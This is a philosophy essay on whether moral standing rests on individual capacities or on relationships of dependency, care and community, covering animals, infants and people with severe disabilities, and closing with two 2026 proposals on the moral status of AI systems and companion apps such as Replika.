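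Hedberg proposes instead that people have a weak duty to help any wild animal whose need is great when helping requires little sacrifice, and a stronger duty if they have made its life worse. He gives the example of a squirrel that a predator has left to die slowly. Palmer suggests that a virtuous person would end its suffering, though nobody has a duty to do so. Hedberg thinks people do have a duty, and he seems right. His view might require the tourists to free a calf stuck in mud beside the road, but not to steer thousands of wildebeest across a river.

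Palmer worries that views like this could commit people to constant intervention in the wild. Wildlife managers can already give animals contraceptives and prevent some diseases, and as this becomes cheaper, even a weak duty could require a lot of intervention. Hedberg could reply that helping some animals may harm others, but that would only be a reason for caution and wouldn't show that we have no responsibility to help wild animals.

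### Does anyone have to agree?

Palmer also thinks that most people have at least weak special obligations to domesticated animals, even if they have never kept one, because they are involved in breeding these animals or benefit from it. In 2015 the philosopher Elijah Weber objected that she had given no good reason to believe this. He defended voluntarism, the view that people acquire special obligations only by consenting to them in some way. Voluntarism offers a simple explanation of why people are usually thought to owe care to a puppy they bring home but not to wildebeest, since they have agreed to look after only the puppy.

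Weber has a point that merely benefiting from something doesn't oblige a person to look after it. A man who enjoys the sight of his neighbour's roses, for example, doesn't have to water them. But a woman who buys bacon every week also helps to pay for breeding the next pigs.

In her reply to Weber, Palmer maintained that people have at least some special obligations to animals without having consented to them. Cases outside farming support her. A driver who carelessly hits a dog has a stronger duty than a passerby to get it to a vet, even though he never agreed to that duty. Weber could say that the driver accepted it by choosing to drive. But if taking a risk counts as consent, a farmer consents to look after pigs by breeding them, even if he denies it, and Weber's view differs little from Palmer's. If consent requires more than that, a farmer can breed thousands of pigs and avoid any special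 obligation to them by never agreeing to one.

Palmer's argument is partly voluntarist. She quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who says that deciding to have a child is a standard way of undertaking parental obligations. Goodin's principle has the advantage of also covering unplanned babies.

### People who avoid dependants

If people acquire duties by taking on dependants, they can apparently avoid those duties by not taking on any. Norlock cites a survey of Canadian households without a dog or cat, in which 58 percent gave "I don't want the responsibility" as a reason. She used to think the same way, and even felt rather virtuous for wanting a pet but not getting one.

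Norlock now thinks she was wrong to infer that, because getting a dog gives someone responsibilities, someone without a dog has none. The dogs and cats in her local shelter already exist and need care, so if she doesn't look after them, someone else must. She describes people like herself as having an "indefinite" dependency relation with animals they could adopt but don't. They avoid the secondary dependence of a pet owner but add to the work of shelter staff, who often suffer from stress and burnout. She concludes that people without pets should, if they can, support the shelters with money, time or political pressure.

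People without children pay taxes for schools, and few think this unfair just because they didn't have the children. Similarly, it may be fair to make people pay for dogs that others bred and abandoned. Norlock's case for helping shelter staff is strong if they are doing work the whole community needs. It is weaker if she means that each person without a pet has a relationship with each dog in the shelter, because almost any stranger in need could then count as a dependant.

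Someone without pets can also have duties to a particular animal. If she sees a dog locked in a hot car, she should at least call the police. *Duties to Companion Animals* (Cooke, 2011) explains such duties by distinguishing three reasons for protecting a pet: it is someone's property, it is in a relationship of care and dependency, and it is sentient. The dog doesn't depend on her as it does on its owner, but its suffering gives her a reason to act.

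### Cars, houseplants and hermits

Goodin, Palmer and Norlock all use dependency to explain who owes what to beings that already matter morally. The stronger claim that anything dependent on care has moral standing would give standing to cars, which break down without servicing, and to houseplants, which die without water.

An obvious reply is that servicing the car is good for the driver but not for the car. Robin Attfield, an environmental philosopher whose work Palmer discusses, similarly holds that a tree has a good of its own and an interest in getting enough water, but that inanimate things have interests only in a metaphorical sense.

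Requiring a dependent thing to have a good of its own excludes the car but not the houseplant. Attfield would accept this, since he gives all living things some standing, though he thinks a sentient animal's flourishing matters much more than a tree's. Anyone who doubts that forgetting to water a fern wrongs it will want to require sentience too. In either case, a property of the dependent being determines whether its dependence matters.

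A defender of the account can reply that a being has standing only if it has a good of its own and also depends on someone's care. But then a healthy hermit who grows his own food would have no standing, and neither would a wildebeest, so a poacher who shot them would wrong neither.

The defender might reply that nobody is really independent, since even the hermit depended on someone when he was a baby. In *What Does It Mean To Depend On Someone?*, published on the Blog of the APA, Anna-Bella Sicilia points out that people tend to notice dependence in those who are old, poor or disabled and to overlook it in everyone else. She borrows Tom Shakespeare's example of the British royal family, who have others cook for them and drive them around, and who use special schools and housing.

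Sicilia's point doesn't make dependency a source of moral standing, though she is right about how selectively people use the word "dependent". On her account, one person depends on another when he expects some work from her and she accepts that the expectation applies to her. He can depend on a friend in this way to indulge a whim, and it would be strange if that gave him moral standing. Her reply also fails for many animals. A sea turtle hatches alone and never receives care from anyone, yet a person who crushed it for fun would plausibly wrong it.

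The defender could broaden dependency to include needing other people's restraint. The hermit and the turtle are both dependent in this sense, because people could kill either one. But then any being whose life others can make worse is also dependent, so the account gives standing to every being with a welfare, as many property theorists already do.

### Does it pay to make others dependent?

If more dependency meant more moral standing, breeders could raise an animal's standing by making it helpless. Many bulldogs can't give birth without surgery, but that doesn't give them higher standing than wolves. Nor does a man raise his wife's standing by preventing her from earning her own money.

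If dependency instead determines who owes care, making others dependent brings obligations. Engster says that nobody should create dependency without being ready to provide the care. He adds that some animals, such as cougars, usually can't live well as pets however hard their owners try. But this rule gives no reason to object to a breeder who produces very helpless dogs and looks after them perfectly.

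A wife whose husband controls all the money has a reason to object even if he is generous, because he could stop whenever he liked. Goodin recognises that some dependency relationships are unacceptable, and he argues that a welfare state can meet the criteria for acceptable ones better than individual charity can. His book *Protecting the Vulnerable* also has a chapter on making people invulnerable as an alternative to protecting them. The wife could become independent if she had her own income. A bulldog can't become independent, but people could breed healthier dogs in future.

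People could also use their dependants as an excuse for not helping others. A rich man might buy twenty horses and then say that feeding them leaves him nothing for people who are starving. Engster would reject this excuse, because he thinks that duties people take on towards animals can't override the duty to help humans in need. The excuse also fails on Goodin's principle, because starving people are still vulnerable to the man's choices after he buys the horses. He can't let the horses starve either, so if he can't afford to help both, he should find the horses another home.

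## Can a relationship create duties for strangers?

A father and his four-year-old daughter pass a stranger while walking beside a canal. The father has to hold her hand and give her supper later. The stranger doesn't have to do either, but must not push her into the water. Anyone who thinks moral standing comes from relationships has to explain the stranger's duty as well as the father's, which looks hard because the stranger has no relationship with the girl.

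McMahan's objection to relational accounts has four steps:

1. A being's moral status gives reasons to every moral agent.
2. So whatever gives the being its status must give reasons to every moral agent.
3. A relationship gives reasons only to the people in it.
4. Therefore a relationship can't give a being its status.

If the girl mattered only because she is her father's daughter, the stranger would have at most an indirect reason not to push her in, namely that her father would be devastated.

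Delon reconstructs the argument in much the same way, though the pre-publication version of his paper says that relationships provide "only agent-neutral reasons". This must be a slip for "agent-relative", the word he uses two paragraphs later. Agent-neutral reasons apply to everyone, so if relationships provided them, McMahan would have no objection.

### My daughter and someone's daughter

The third step is open to doubt. Only her parents can have the reason "she is my daughter", but anyone can have the reason "she is someone's daughter", which is also about a relationship. Ownership works the same way. If a bicycle belongs to somebody, everyone else has a reason not to ride off on it, including people who will never meet the owner.

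Philosophers draw the line between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons in several incompatible ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. In *Against Moral Individualism*, Bell (2023) argues that neither of the two main ways of drawing it prevents relational properties from giving reasons to everyone, and concludes that moral individualism is false. Her argument removes one defence of individualism, but an individualist could look for another. The bicycle's relationship with its owner gives everyone a reason even though nobody can wrong the bicycle.

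Delon replies more directly that parents can look after their children only with support from schools, doctors and the rest of society, and only if other people accept that parents will put their own children first. So everyone else has what he calls second-order reasons, which are reasons to let parents act on their reasons to care for their children. Suppose the girl's school rings her father at work because she has a fever. His boss has never met her but has a reason to let him leave, and on Delon's view the boss owes this to the girl as well as to her father. Similarly, Delon says that an owner who neglects her cat wrongs it, and that other people have a reason to prevent this or at least to blame her.

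He seems right about the boss. A relationship can therefore create duties for strangers, including duties to the child herself. But it doesn't follow that the relationship gives her moral standing. If the father had wanted to go home and water a fern, the boss would have owed nothing to the fern. The relationship explains why the boss should let the father leave rather than the man at the next desk. The girl's fever matters because she feels ill. McMahan could accept all of these claims.

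### An infant nobody loves

A better test for relational accounts is a child with no significant relationships. Suppose a couple abandon their newborn in an empty house, and nobody else knows she exists. A stranger then finds her. Almost everyone thinks he would wrong her by killing her, and that it would be as bad as killing an infant whose parents love her.

This case is also a problem for McMahan, who thinks full moral status depends on higher psychological capacities that newborns lack. Häyry (2016), in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*, explains that a view like this can protect newborns only through their simpler interests, such as avoiding pain, and through the value other people place on them. The abandoned infant has only the first protection, because nobody values her. Häyry adds that practically no one believes healthy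 babies should die because their parents and community have abandoned them.

Delon's 2015 account does somewhat better. It gives the infant some status for her capacities and more for her vulnerability, since she will die unless the surveyor acts. But she has no parents for the surveyor to support, so she lacks whatever status comes from someone's special care for her. An infant with loving parents would therefore have slightly more status, which is the inequality the test is meant to rule out.

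### Some mother's child

Kittay says that raising her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities, taught her not to make thought and reason the centre of humanity. She holds that Sesha has full moral status because she is "some mother's child". Häyry reports that Kittay locates a person's worth in relationships of care, affection and trust. Kittay defines the kind of relation that confers this worth as "a place in a matrix of relationships embedded in social practices".

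The mention of social practices is what might bring in strangers. A mother can't bring up her daughter as a full member of society if doctors and bus drivers treat the girl as less than that. This suggests an argument:

1. Every human being is some mother's child.
2. A mother has to care for her child as someone with full moral status.
3. She can't do this properly unless other people recognise the child's status too.
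4. Therefore other people must recognise it.

The conclusion needs a further premise, that people owe it to parents to make their work possible, which is plausible up to a point. But a man who has spent thirty years on his garden can also ask his neighbours not to trample it, and they can respect his work without thinking the garden has moral status. If strangers must recognise Sesha's status and not just her mother's efforts, something about Sesha, or about being a child, must distinguish her from a garden.

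The abandoned infant has no mother if "mother" means someone who gives care. If it means whoever gave birth, the infant has a mother, but puppies have mothers in this sense too. Kittay could say that the mother must be human, but then the infant's status would depend on her ancestry rather than on care. Or Kittay could say that every child ought to have someone to mother her, even if nobody does. This is surely true, but only because the child already matters.

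Kittay also compares the human species to a family. This would cover the abandoned infant and make the surveyor a sort of relative. McMahan thinks the comparison fails. Parents and children have a close personal relationship, and members of a culture share values, but two humans may have only their biology in common. He thinks belonging to the same species is more like belonging to the same race, which most people now regard as a bad reason for favouring anyone. He adds that favouring humans helps a small number of people with severe disabilities but encourages the mistreatment of an enormous number of animals.

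Kittay replies that humans share much more than biology, including hopes, fears and ways of knowing the world. But this reply makes it harder to include people with the most severe disabilities. Some of them can't share a human life if that requires language and culture, and McMahan points out that if it requires only affection and company, some dogs share it more fully than they do. He quotes a memoir by the philosopher George Pitcher, who called his dogs Lupa and Remus "our surrogate children" and worried about them as a devoted father would. Häyry makes a similar point about pets and thinks Kittay excludes them only because she has already decided that all humans must be included and all animals excluded.

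Perhaps people with severe disabilities share in human life simply because we treat them as fellow humans. This suggestion faces the same objection as the view that slaves lacked standing because their society ignored them. McMahan points out that, not long ago, most people with severe disabilities were neglected in dismal institutions, and the suggestion implies that they had less status then than they have now. These people were in much the same position as the abandoned infant, and they are the people a relational account most needs to protect.

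Kittay also doubts whether anyone can say with certainty that a human being has the mental capacities of an animal, or even what this means. McMahan, in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, answers with the example of a conscious fetus at seven months. It has no self-awareness, understands no signs and can't reason about means and ends, while an adult chimpanzee can do all these things to some extent. A genetic defect or an injury could stop the fetus's brain from developing further, and it might grow into an adult whose mental capacities remained below the chimpanzee's. McMahan is probably right that there are such people, but it is hard to know what someone who can't speak understands, so Kittay is right to be cautious about identifying them.

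*Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* offers a compromise between capacity-based and relational accounts. It accepts that most humans with profound disabilities are persons in the morally important sense, and that a few may not be. Those few still deserve equal consideration, on this view, because they stand in a special relation to persons. The abandoned infant lacks this relation if it requires a person who loves her. If being born to persons is enough, she has it, but the view then faces the same difficulties as Kittay's appeal to family.

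### Rearing a person

Jaworska and Tannenbaum, in a paper from 2014, try to explain how a relationship between two people could matter to everyone else. Their argument relies on the fact that the same movement can belong to different activities. A four-year-old who moves a chess knight to the square her grandmother points at is playing chess, though not very well. A cat that knocks the knight onto the same square isn't playing at all. The grandmother's teaching makes the difference, because she is guiding the child towards playing on her own. Jaworska and Tannenbaum think something similar happens when an adult rears a baby:

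1. Adults have full moral status because they can do such things as act on reasons and care about others.
2. Someone who rears a baby as a future person guides her through simple versions of these activities.
3. With this guidance, the baby takes part in the activities themselves, though incompletely.
4. A being that can take part in them even incompletely has a higher moral status than an animal with otherwise similar abilities.

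This is a good but limited answer to McMahan. The grandmother has her own reasons to teach the child, but it is a fact for everyone that the child is playing chess. Similarly, a parent's guidance can change what a baby is doing, and the baby's activity can matter to people who have never met the parent.

It is less clear why taking part in an activity incompletely should give someone full status. A beginner at chess deserves encouragement, but not the title of grandmaster. Someone could agree that the baby has begun to act on reasons and still conclude that she has only begun to have the status of a person.

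Nobody is rearing the abandoned infant, so if her status required someone to rear her, killing her would be less serious than killing an infant who is being reared. Jaworska and Tannenbaum avoid this implication because they appeal to her ability to take part in a rearing relationship, which she has even without a partner. That gives the right result, for a reason that applies to the surveyor, but it makes a capacity the ground of her status. The relationship only helps to explain why the capacity is important.

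Jaworska and Tannenbaum also have to explain why an eccentric couple couldn't raise a puppy's status by rearing it as a future person. They again rely on the claim that a dog, unlike a child, can flourish without learning to reason. They say this even of a child who will never learn to reason, because they think she is missing something she needs. McMahan would deny this, because he judges how well an individual's life is going by what is possible given its own nature, not by what is normal for its species. By that standard, the child could flourish without reasoning, just as the dog can. Jaworska and Tannenbaum therefore need to judge flourishing by species, which brings them closer to Carl Cohen's argument about kinds than they would probably like.

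### The capacity for community

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who works on African ethics, explicitly bases moral status on a capacity. He takes from the African tradition the idea that good communal relationships have two parts. People think of themselves as "we" and do things together, and they help each other out of sympathy, for the other's sake. According to Metz, a being's moral status depends on how capable it is of being in such a relationship with ordinary human beings.

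A being can take part in communal friendship by offering it or by receiving it. Most adults can do both, and Metz gives them full status. A mouse can't think of itself and a human as "we", but a human can sympathise with it and help it, so it has partial status. A stone has none, because nothing anyone does can be good for it. Metz thinks a human with severe disabilities ranks above an animal with a similar mind because, even if neither can offer communal friendship, people are much better able to include the human in it.

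McMahan's objection doesn't apply to this view, since a being can have the capacity for a relationship without being in one. So the abandoned infant has some status, because people readily sympathise with babies and the surveyor could sympathise with her as soon as he saw her. But she can't yet care about him in return, so she has less than full status if only her present capacities count. Counting the capacities she will have as an adult would give full status to her and probably to a fetus, but not to a child whose mind will never develop.

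A being's capacity to receive friendship also depends partly on the people who would give it. Humans find it easier to sympathise with pandas than with eels, and this seems a poor reason to rank pandas higher. If people lost their tenderness for babies, the abandoned infant would be less able to receive their friendship, and Metz would have to say that her moral status had fallen even though she had not changed. He could avoid this by basing the standard on what humans are normally like, but that makes it more puzzling why human tastes should matter at all.

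### Persons and their communities

In *Relational nonhuman personhood*, Delon (2023) develops a more thoroughly relational account than he had offered eight years earlier. He uses "person" for any being to which others owe directed duties, so the term covers his cat as well as his colleagues. In his view, a community consists of persons who interact, and nobody becomes a person without a community.

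Delon borrows the idea of "person-space" from Marya Schechtman, who uses it to mean the network of practices in which people name children, teach them, love them, hold them to account and mourn them. Schechtman thinks an infant who will never speak has a place in person-space because her family and society bring her into it. She doesn't think a real dog can. Delon replies that if being brought into a person's life is enough for the child, Schechtman needs to explain why it isn't enough for the dog. He also thinks some animals may have a person-space of their own. Whales and elephants, for example, have friendships and traditions whether or not any human recognises them.

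Delon connects this social network with moral status through flourishing. He holds that a being's status depends only on the properties and relations that affect which goods are available to it and good for it. A pet cat needs a home among humans to live well, so her place in that home is relevant to what others owe her. Jaworska and Tannenbaum object to arguments like this because what helps a being to flourish is different from what gives it moral status. Delon answers that both depend on the being's interests. He is right that nobody can know what a cat is owed without knowing what is good for her. But knowing what is good for a being doesn't settle whether anyone can wrong it, since even a fern has conditions in which it does well.

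Delon also addresses McMahan's objection. In his view, his duty to feed his cat is only a special obligation, which he has because he looks after her. But he and every other member of his community also have duties to cats they have never met, because those cats belong to the community too. For instance, they should support adoption and rescue a cat in trouble.

McMahan could reply that members of a community are only some moral agents, so a visiting Martian would be free to drown the cat. Delon can answer with the definition of the moral community he adopts from Henry Richardson, which includes all persons who can wrong one another or be wronged and leaves open who they are. The Martian belongs to this community because he can wrong the cat. But then membership can't explain why he can wrong her, since the two share a community only if he already can.

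Delon responds to the case of the unloved infant by arguing that membership in person-space doesn't require anyone's affection, so a hermit who has left society is still a person. If a child has never had a place in person-space, he thinks people still owe her what they owe to persons, provided that a place there would be good for her. He mentions feral children, whom he regards as rare exceptions, and admits that the reasons in such cases are "slightly different". The abandoned infant therefore gets full status, but only because she needs a community she lacks, and that need comes from the kind of creature she is. Delon accepts that some capacities matter, especially those that determine what is good for a being, but he argues that the infant's good can't be separated from the social conditions it requires. His account still appeals to a relation, though in her case it is one she would benefit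 from rather than one she is already in.

The account also has a drawback for wild animals. Delon says many of them fare better without humans and may not count as persons, though they still have what he calls basic moral status. By his definitions, someone who tortured such an animal would act wrongly but would not wrong the animal itself. Delon seems uncomfortable with this, because he also writes that nonpersons make claims on people.

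### Is anyone really a stranger?

McMahan assumes that the man on the towpath has no relationship with the girl. In *Moral friends?*, Vandieken questions this kind of assumption. Philosophers usually think relationships create exceptions to an impartial morality that does not itself depend on relationships. Vandieken defends an idea he finds in T. M. Scanlon's work, that ordinary duties between strangers also come from a relationship that all rational beings share.

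The philosopher Samuel Scheffler doubts that strangers have a relationship that creates duties between them. John owes his friend Lou a hospital visit because they are friends, but his duty to a passer-by not to tread on her foot doesn't depend on friendship. Scheffler thinks a genuine relationship requires some shared history and familiarity. Being taller than someone is also a relation, but it gives nobody a reason to act, and the same may be true of shared rationality.

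Scheffler also suspects that the moral relationship is an ideal that people might reach by behaving well, and so can't explain why they should. Vandieken illustrates the worry with a man who meets Jane at a party and then hears that she is in hospital. He has a reason to visit her, because he hopes they will become friends. But if he stays at home, she can't complain that he has let her down as a friend, since they aren't friends yet.

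Vandieken replies that not every relationship needs a history. Citizens of the same country can owe each other things although most will never meet. Similarly, he argues, rational beings have a relationship simply because they are rational. This relationship matters to them because they are all vulnerable to one another's attitudes. A stranger who insults someone can injure her, as a friend can, by failing to recognise her as a person with claims of her own.

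If Vandieken is right, McMahan can keep the third step of his argument, because a relationship that gives reasons only to the people in it can still give reasons to every moral agent. But people enter this relationship by being rational, so membership depends on a property of the individual. Infants are not yet rational, so the relationship excludes them, whether they are abandoned or have parents who adore them. This is not a mistake, because Vandieken is trying to explain what rational agents owe each other. But someone who wanted to use his account for infants would need a different condition for joining, and if that condition were sentience, the relationship would also include mice.

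Crary (2010), in *Minding What Already Matters*, challenges an earlier step in moral individualism. Individualists first describe a creature's capacities and then ask how much those capacities are worth. Crary thinks nobody can describe them without already having some sense of what matters in the life of such a creature. The infant may turn her head when the surveyor speaks. To see her as looking for company, and not just moving her neck, he has to know what a voice means to a human baby. Crary concludes that simply being human matters morally, and she thinks the same about being an animal.

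Her view gives the abandoned infant full status at once, because the infant is a human being and the surveyor can see that she is. It doesn't matter who loves the infant or what she can do, and the surveyor needs no connection with her beyond knowing what human life is like. But "human" then has to mean something more than membership of a biological species, and it is hard to say what.

McMahan makes this point against Cora Diamond, whose work belongs to the same tradition as Crary's. Diamond says people with severe disabilities have "a human life to lead", even if they never exercise any distinctively human capacity. McMahan asks what they have that his dog lacks, apart from their biology. Diamond also says that children learn the difference between humans and animals partly at the dinner table: "We are around the table and they are on it." McMahan replies that inherited concepts may reflect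 the moral mistakes of the people who formed them. Many earlier societies, for instance, saw no more reason to respect the corpses of other tribes than those of animals.

Some philosophers would stay confident about the infant despite these arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* mentions two who borrow a strategy from G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. He was surer that he had hands than of any premise in their arguments. Likewise, someone may be surer that the surveyor would wrong the infant by killing her than that status must come from intrinsic properties. This is a reasonable way to resist McMahan's conclusion about humans, but it doesn't explain why the infant has her status, and it doesn't support anyone who wants to deny the same status to his dog.

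## Can relations and properties be combined?

One way to combine properties and relations is to let a property such as sentience determine which beings have moral standing, and let relations determine who owes them what. Valentini develops this approach for dogs in *Canine Justice*.

### Standing from properties, duties from relations

Palmer bases duties to assist animals on human responsibility for their vulnerability. Valentini looks to cooperation instead. Many political philosophers, following John Rawls, think that people who keep a society going together owe each other a fair return, which they don't owe to foreigners. Valentini argues that anyone who accepts this should include dogs:

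1. Dogs matter morally because they are sentient and have lives to lead.
2. A society owes justice to everyone who matters morally and cooperates in it.
3. Dogs cooperate in human societies.
4. Therefore human societies owe justice to dogs.

Valentini takes the first two premises from other philosophers and concentrates on the third. Dogs herd cattle, guide blind people and help rescue teams. Pets relieve loneliness and get their owners to exercise, and she compares them to housewives, who contribute to society without conventional jobs. To work out a fair return, she asks what terms dogs would accept if they could. Her suggestions include checks on people who want to adopt a dog, a ban on cosmetic surgery, traffic-free places to run, and official representatives.

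A critic might say that dogs never chose to cooperate, so people are exploiting them. Valentini replies that workers in a country they can't leave have no real choice either, and that the remedy is to give them fair terms. This is a good answer for guide dogs, but it wouldn't work for pigs on an industrial farm, because no pig would accept terms that end in its slaughter.

Valentini also has a sort of cooperative relationship with her computer, but she thinks it would be absurd to owe it justice. On her view, cooperation adds to what people owe a being only if the being already matters. Anyone who accepts this must give up the idea that a relationship can give a being moral standing, and McMahan could accept nearly all of the view. Its advantage is that a dog keeps its standing even if people stop caring about it.

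### Several principles at once

Warren (1997) gives relations a larger role. In a book called *Moral Status*, she argues that no single property can be the only criterion, and she proposes seven principles. The blog post *Warren's Multi-criterial theory of moral status* (2008) divides them into three that rely on intrinsic properties and four that rely on relational ones. In brief:

1. People should not harm living things without good reason.
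2. They should not be cruel to sentient beings.
3. Moral agents have full and equal basic rights.
4. Sentient humans who are not moral agents have the same rights, as far as their capacities allow.
5. Things that are important to an ecosystem can have a stronger status than their intrinsic properties would give them.
6. So can nonhuman members of communities that include humans.
7. People should respect one another's views about what has status, where this is feasible and morally permissible.

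Under the sixth principle, a family's dog has higher status than a feral dog with an identical mind. The seventh could protect the Buddhas of Bamiyan, ancient statues the Taliban dynamited in 2001. Someone who saw nothing special in them would still have had a reason to leave them alone, because they mattered to other people.

Warren thinks this variety brings moral theory closer to common sense, and the philosopher Mary Warnock, who reviewed the book, agreed that it fits how most people feel. But a theory that fits people's feelings may also repeat their mistakes, since most people feel that dogs are companions and pigs are food.

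A more serious objection comes from Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*. Warren sometimes defends giving things moral status on practical grounds, for example by saying that humans may need to protect plant and animal species in order to flourish. Lovering objects that a racist could argue in the same way:

1. People may give a being moral status because doing so helps some group to flourish.
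2. Giving full status only to white people would help white people to flourish.
3. Therefore people may give full status only to white people.

Lovering suggests that Warren could reply that principles based on intrinsic properties always take priority, so practical aims can't override them. Every moral agent would then have full and equal rights, whatever anyone would gain by denying them. This reply protects adults of every race, but it protects animals less. A town that gave extra status to pedigree dogs and none to mongrels wouldn't break any rule as long as it wasn't cruel to the mongrels.

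Warren's theory also lacks a single explanation of why things matter, so her principles can conflict. In Hawaii, for example, feral pigs are destroying a rainforest. Her principle about ecosystems supports protecting the forest, but her principle about cruelty supports sparing the pigs, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each principle.

### Membership in human society

Anderson (2005) uses the example of the pigs in Hawaii in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*. She thinks that defenders of animal welfare, animal rights and the environment have each identified something valuable, but none has found a principle that gives due weight to all of these values. In her view, what an animal can claim depends on its capacities, its species and its relations with the people who would have to respect the claim.

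Anderson argues for this by comparing toddlers with dolphins and great apes, whose mental capacities may be at least as great. Toddlers have a right to food, shelter and love from humans. If rights came directly from capacities, dolphins would have this right too. A follower of Singer could answer that dolphins are better off finding their own food. So Anderson imagines that their food supply collapses and that they will starve unless people feed them. People might do so out of sympathy, or to preserve the ecosystem, but she thinks no individual dolphin has a right to it. Her reasoning is roughly this:

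1. Nobody can have a right to provision unless someone in particular has the duty to provide.
2. Only membership in a society can settle who has that duty.
3. Dolphins in the ocean are not members of human society.
4. Therefore they have no right to provision.

Anderson thinks rights against attack are different, because everyone can refrain from attacking without first dividing up the work. Anyone born to a member of society is also a member, so an infant abandoned by her parents still has a claim to food and care. Domesticated and captive animals also count as members, because people have taken them in and left them no other way to live.

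The second premise is doubtful. Several governments could agree to share the cost of feeding starving dolphins and put one coastguard in charge of it. This would settle who had to feed them without bringing them into human society. Anderson could say that the agreement made the dolphins members of some wider society, but then they would be members because people had decided to help them, so membership couldn't be the reason for helping.

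Anderson sets four conditions on animals' rights. An animal has rights beyond protection from wanton cruelty only if humans can live in peace with it, whether by living together, keeping it captive or living apart. It has a right to provision only if people have brought it into their society. It has a right to join that society only if it needs to live with humans, and a right to stay out only if living with them would be bad for it. Under the third condition, a feral dog that needs human company to live well may have a right to a home, which a wolf doesn't have.

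Anderson's condition about peace excludes the rats and mice that live in people's houses. They can't adjust their behaviour to suit anyone else, so she thinks people may kill them, even painfully if necessary. She admits that rat droppings in a bedroom are a small harm compared with a painful death, but she argues that nobody can reasonably ask people to surrender their homes to animals that will never compromise.

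But suppose a brain injury makes a man attack everyone who comes near him, and he will never learn to stop. People may confine him, but they may not poison him just because confining him is a nuisance. Anderson would point out that humans are by nature fit to live with one another. That appeals to the man's species, not to any relationship people can have with him. It is therefore open to the same question as Carl Cohen's argument about kinds: why should the capacities of other humans decide how people treat this one?

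### Being able to have a relationship

Other philosophers look to the ability to have relationships, as Metz does with the capacity for communal friendship. Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, reaches a similar view by thinking about pets. T. M. Scanlon holds that we can wrong only beings to whom it makes sense to justify ourselves, so he thinks hurting a dog can be wrong without wronging the dog. Elmore disagrees, partly because after shouting at his own dog over something trivial, he feels that he has wronged her and tries to make it up to her with petting or a treat.

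Elmore extends this to animals that nobody keeps:

1. People owe duties to their pets because of their relationships with them.
2. These relationships are possible because the pets have certain capacities, such as affection and expectation.
3. It would be arbitrary to respect these capacities in pets and ignore them in other animals.
4. Therefore people owe duties to every animal that has them.

Everyone has general duties to dogs and pigs alike, since pigs could easily have become common companions. An owner also has special duties to her own dog.

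Elmore supports the third step with an example from Scanlon about a friend who would steal a stranger's kidney to save your life. The friend seems devoted, but he values you only because he happens to like you, and if he stopped, he might steal your kidneys too. Elmore thinks people who love dogs and eat pigs behave like this friend. The comparison is good, but it counts against relationships as a source of standing, because the friend's mistake is that he doesn't respect you for what you are apart from the friendship.

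Elmore's account of general duties is therefore property-based, although people may discover the relevant properties by living with animals. It is also unclear why the ability to form relationships should be one of those properties, since Elmore allows that sentience might be enough by itself. If it is, a sea turtle that can suffer has standing whether or not it can form relationships.

Elmore's appeal to remorse has a weakness too. He attributes a lack of remorse towards animals to a human-centred culture, but he would also have to explain misplaced remorse, such as a child might feel about the robot Robovie after watching an adult order it into a closet.

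### Properties in their setting

Another option is to question the contrast between properties and relations. In her 2024 eco-relational approach, Anna Puzio keeps properties but understands them through bodies, contexts and actions.

Anderson's discussion of dignity shows how properties and relations might be combined. She imagines relatives who visit a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease and find her naked, eating from a bowl like a dog. They are right to be shocked, even if the woman can no longer understand her situation. Yet dressing a dog and feeding it with a spoon would make it ridiculous. What dignity requires depends on the kind of body a being has and on how humans live with beings of that kind, so nobody could discover it by studying the woman's brain or the dog's.

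Someone who understands properties this way gives up a test that works the same everywhere. This view may be right for dignity, and perhaps for intelligence, since a dog that can't work a latch may still follow a scent for miles. It is less convincing for pain, because a dog's surroundings can affect how much a broken leg hurts but don't determine what counts as hurting.

### Two proposals about AI

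Two papers from 2026 agree that people can decide how to treat AI systems without first finding out whether the systems are sentient, but for different reasons. *Alignment Is Not Enough* bases this on the relationships people have with the systems, while Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, base it on the systems' ability to reason and act morally.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* starts from the claim that nobody can verify what goes on inside an AI system. It proposes a framework called Relate, which sorts people's dealings with AI into four tiers. The first covers tools such as search engines, and the second covers systems that adapt to their users, such as recommendation algorithms. The third covers chatbots that remember people and respond to their moods, and the fourth covers companions designed for deep attachment. Developers' duties increase with each tier. They include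 telling users that a system is adapting to them and, for companions, supporting users before a companion's personality changes.

The paper's main example is Replika, a companion app. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, the company removed romantic features without warning its users, and many of them grieved. The share of posts about mental health on a Replika forum rose from 0.13 to 0.65 percent.

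This is a good reason to protect users, and nearly all the duties in the framework do that. These duties don't require Replika to have moral standing. A government could impose them on the makers of a product that everyone knew felt nothing, just as it regulates slot machines. For the deepest attachments, the paper also recommends precaution, on the ground that wrongly denying standing to a conscious being is worse than wrongly granting it, but this makes the possibility of consciousness relevant after all.

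The paper also wrongly assumes that theories based on sentience require proof of sentience before anyone can act. A cook can stun a lobster because it might feel pain. The paper recognises the danger that people will feel obligations to robot vacuum cleaners they have named. It tries to avoid this by requiring a sustained relationship in which the system adapts and responds, though it admits that there is no sharp line between an adaptive tool and an emotional relationship.

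Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take their idea of a person from Rawls's later political philosophy, in which a being is a full member of society if it has two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, which enables it to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue its own idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. They don't think current AI systems have these powers, or that the powers will emerge by themselves, but they think developers may soon be able to build systems that have them.

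Suppose such systems have worked alongside humans, followed just rules and pursued their own aims. The humans then refuse them a share of what everyone has produced because the systems feel nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar sum up these terms as "you may put in but you cannot take out." They think nobody could justify such terms to systems that can give and assess reasons as well as humans can.

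They add that a tiny change in sentience couldn't justify a huge change in status. If persons had to be sentient, a system with both powers would go from the status of a chair to that of a citizen when an upgrade made it as sentient as a shrimp. A critic can reply that the change isn't tiny, because before the upgrade nothing could feel good or bad to the system.

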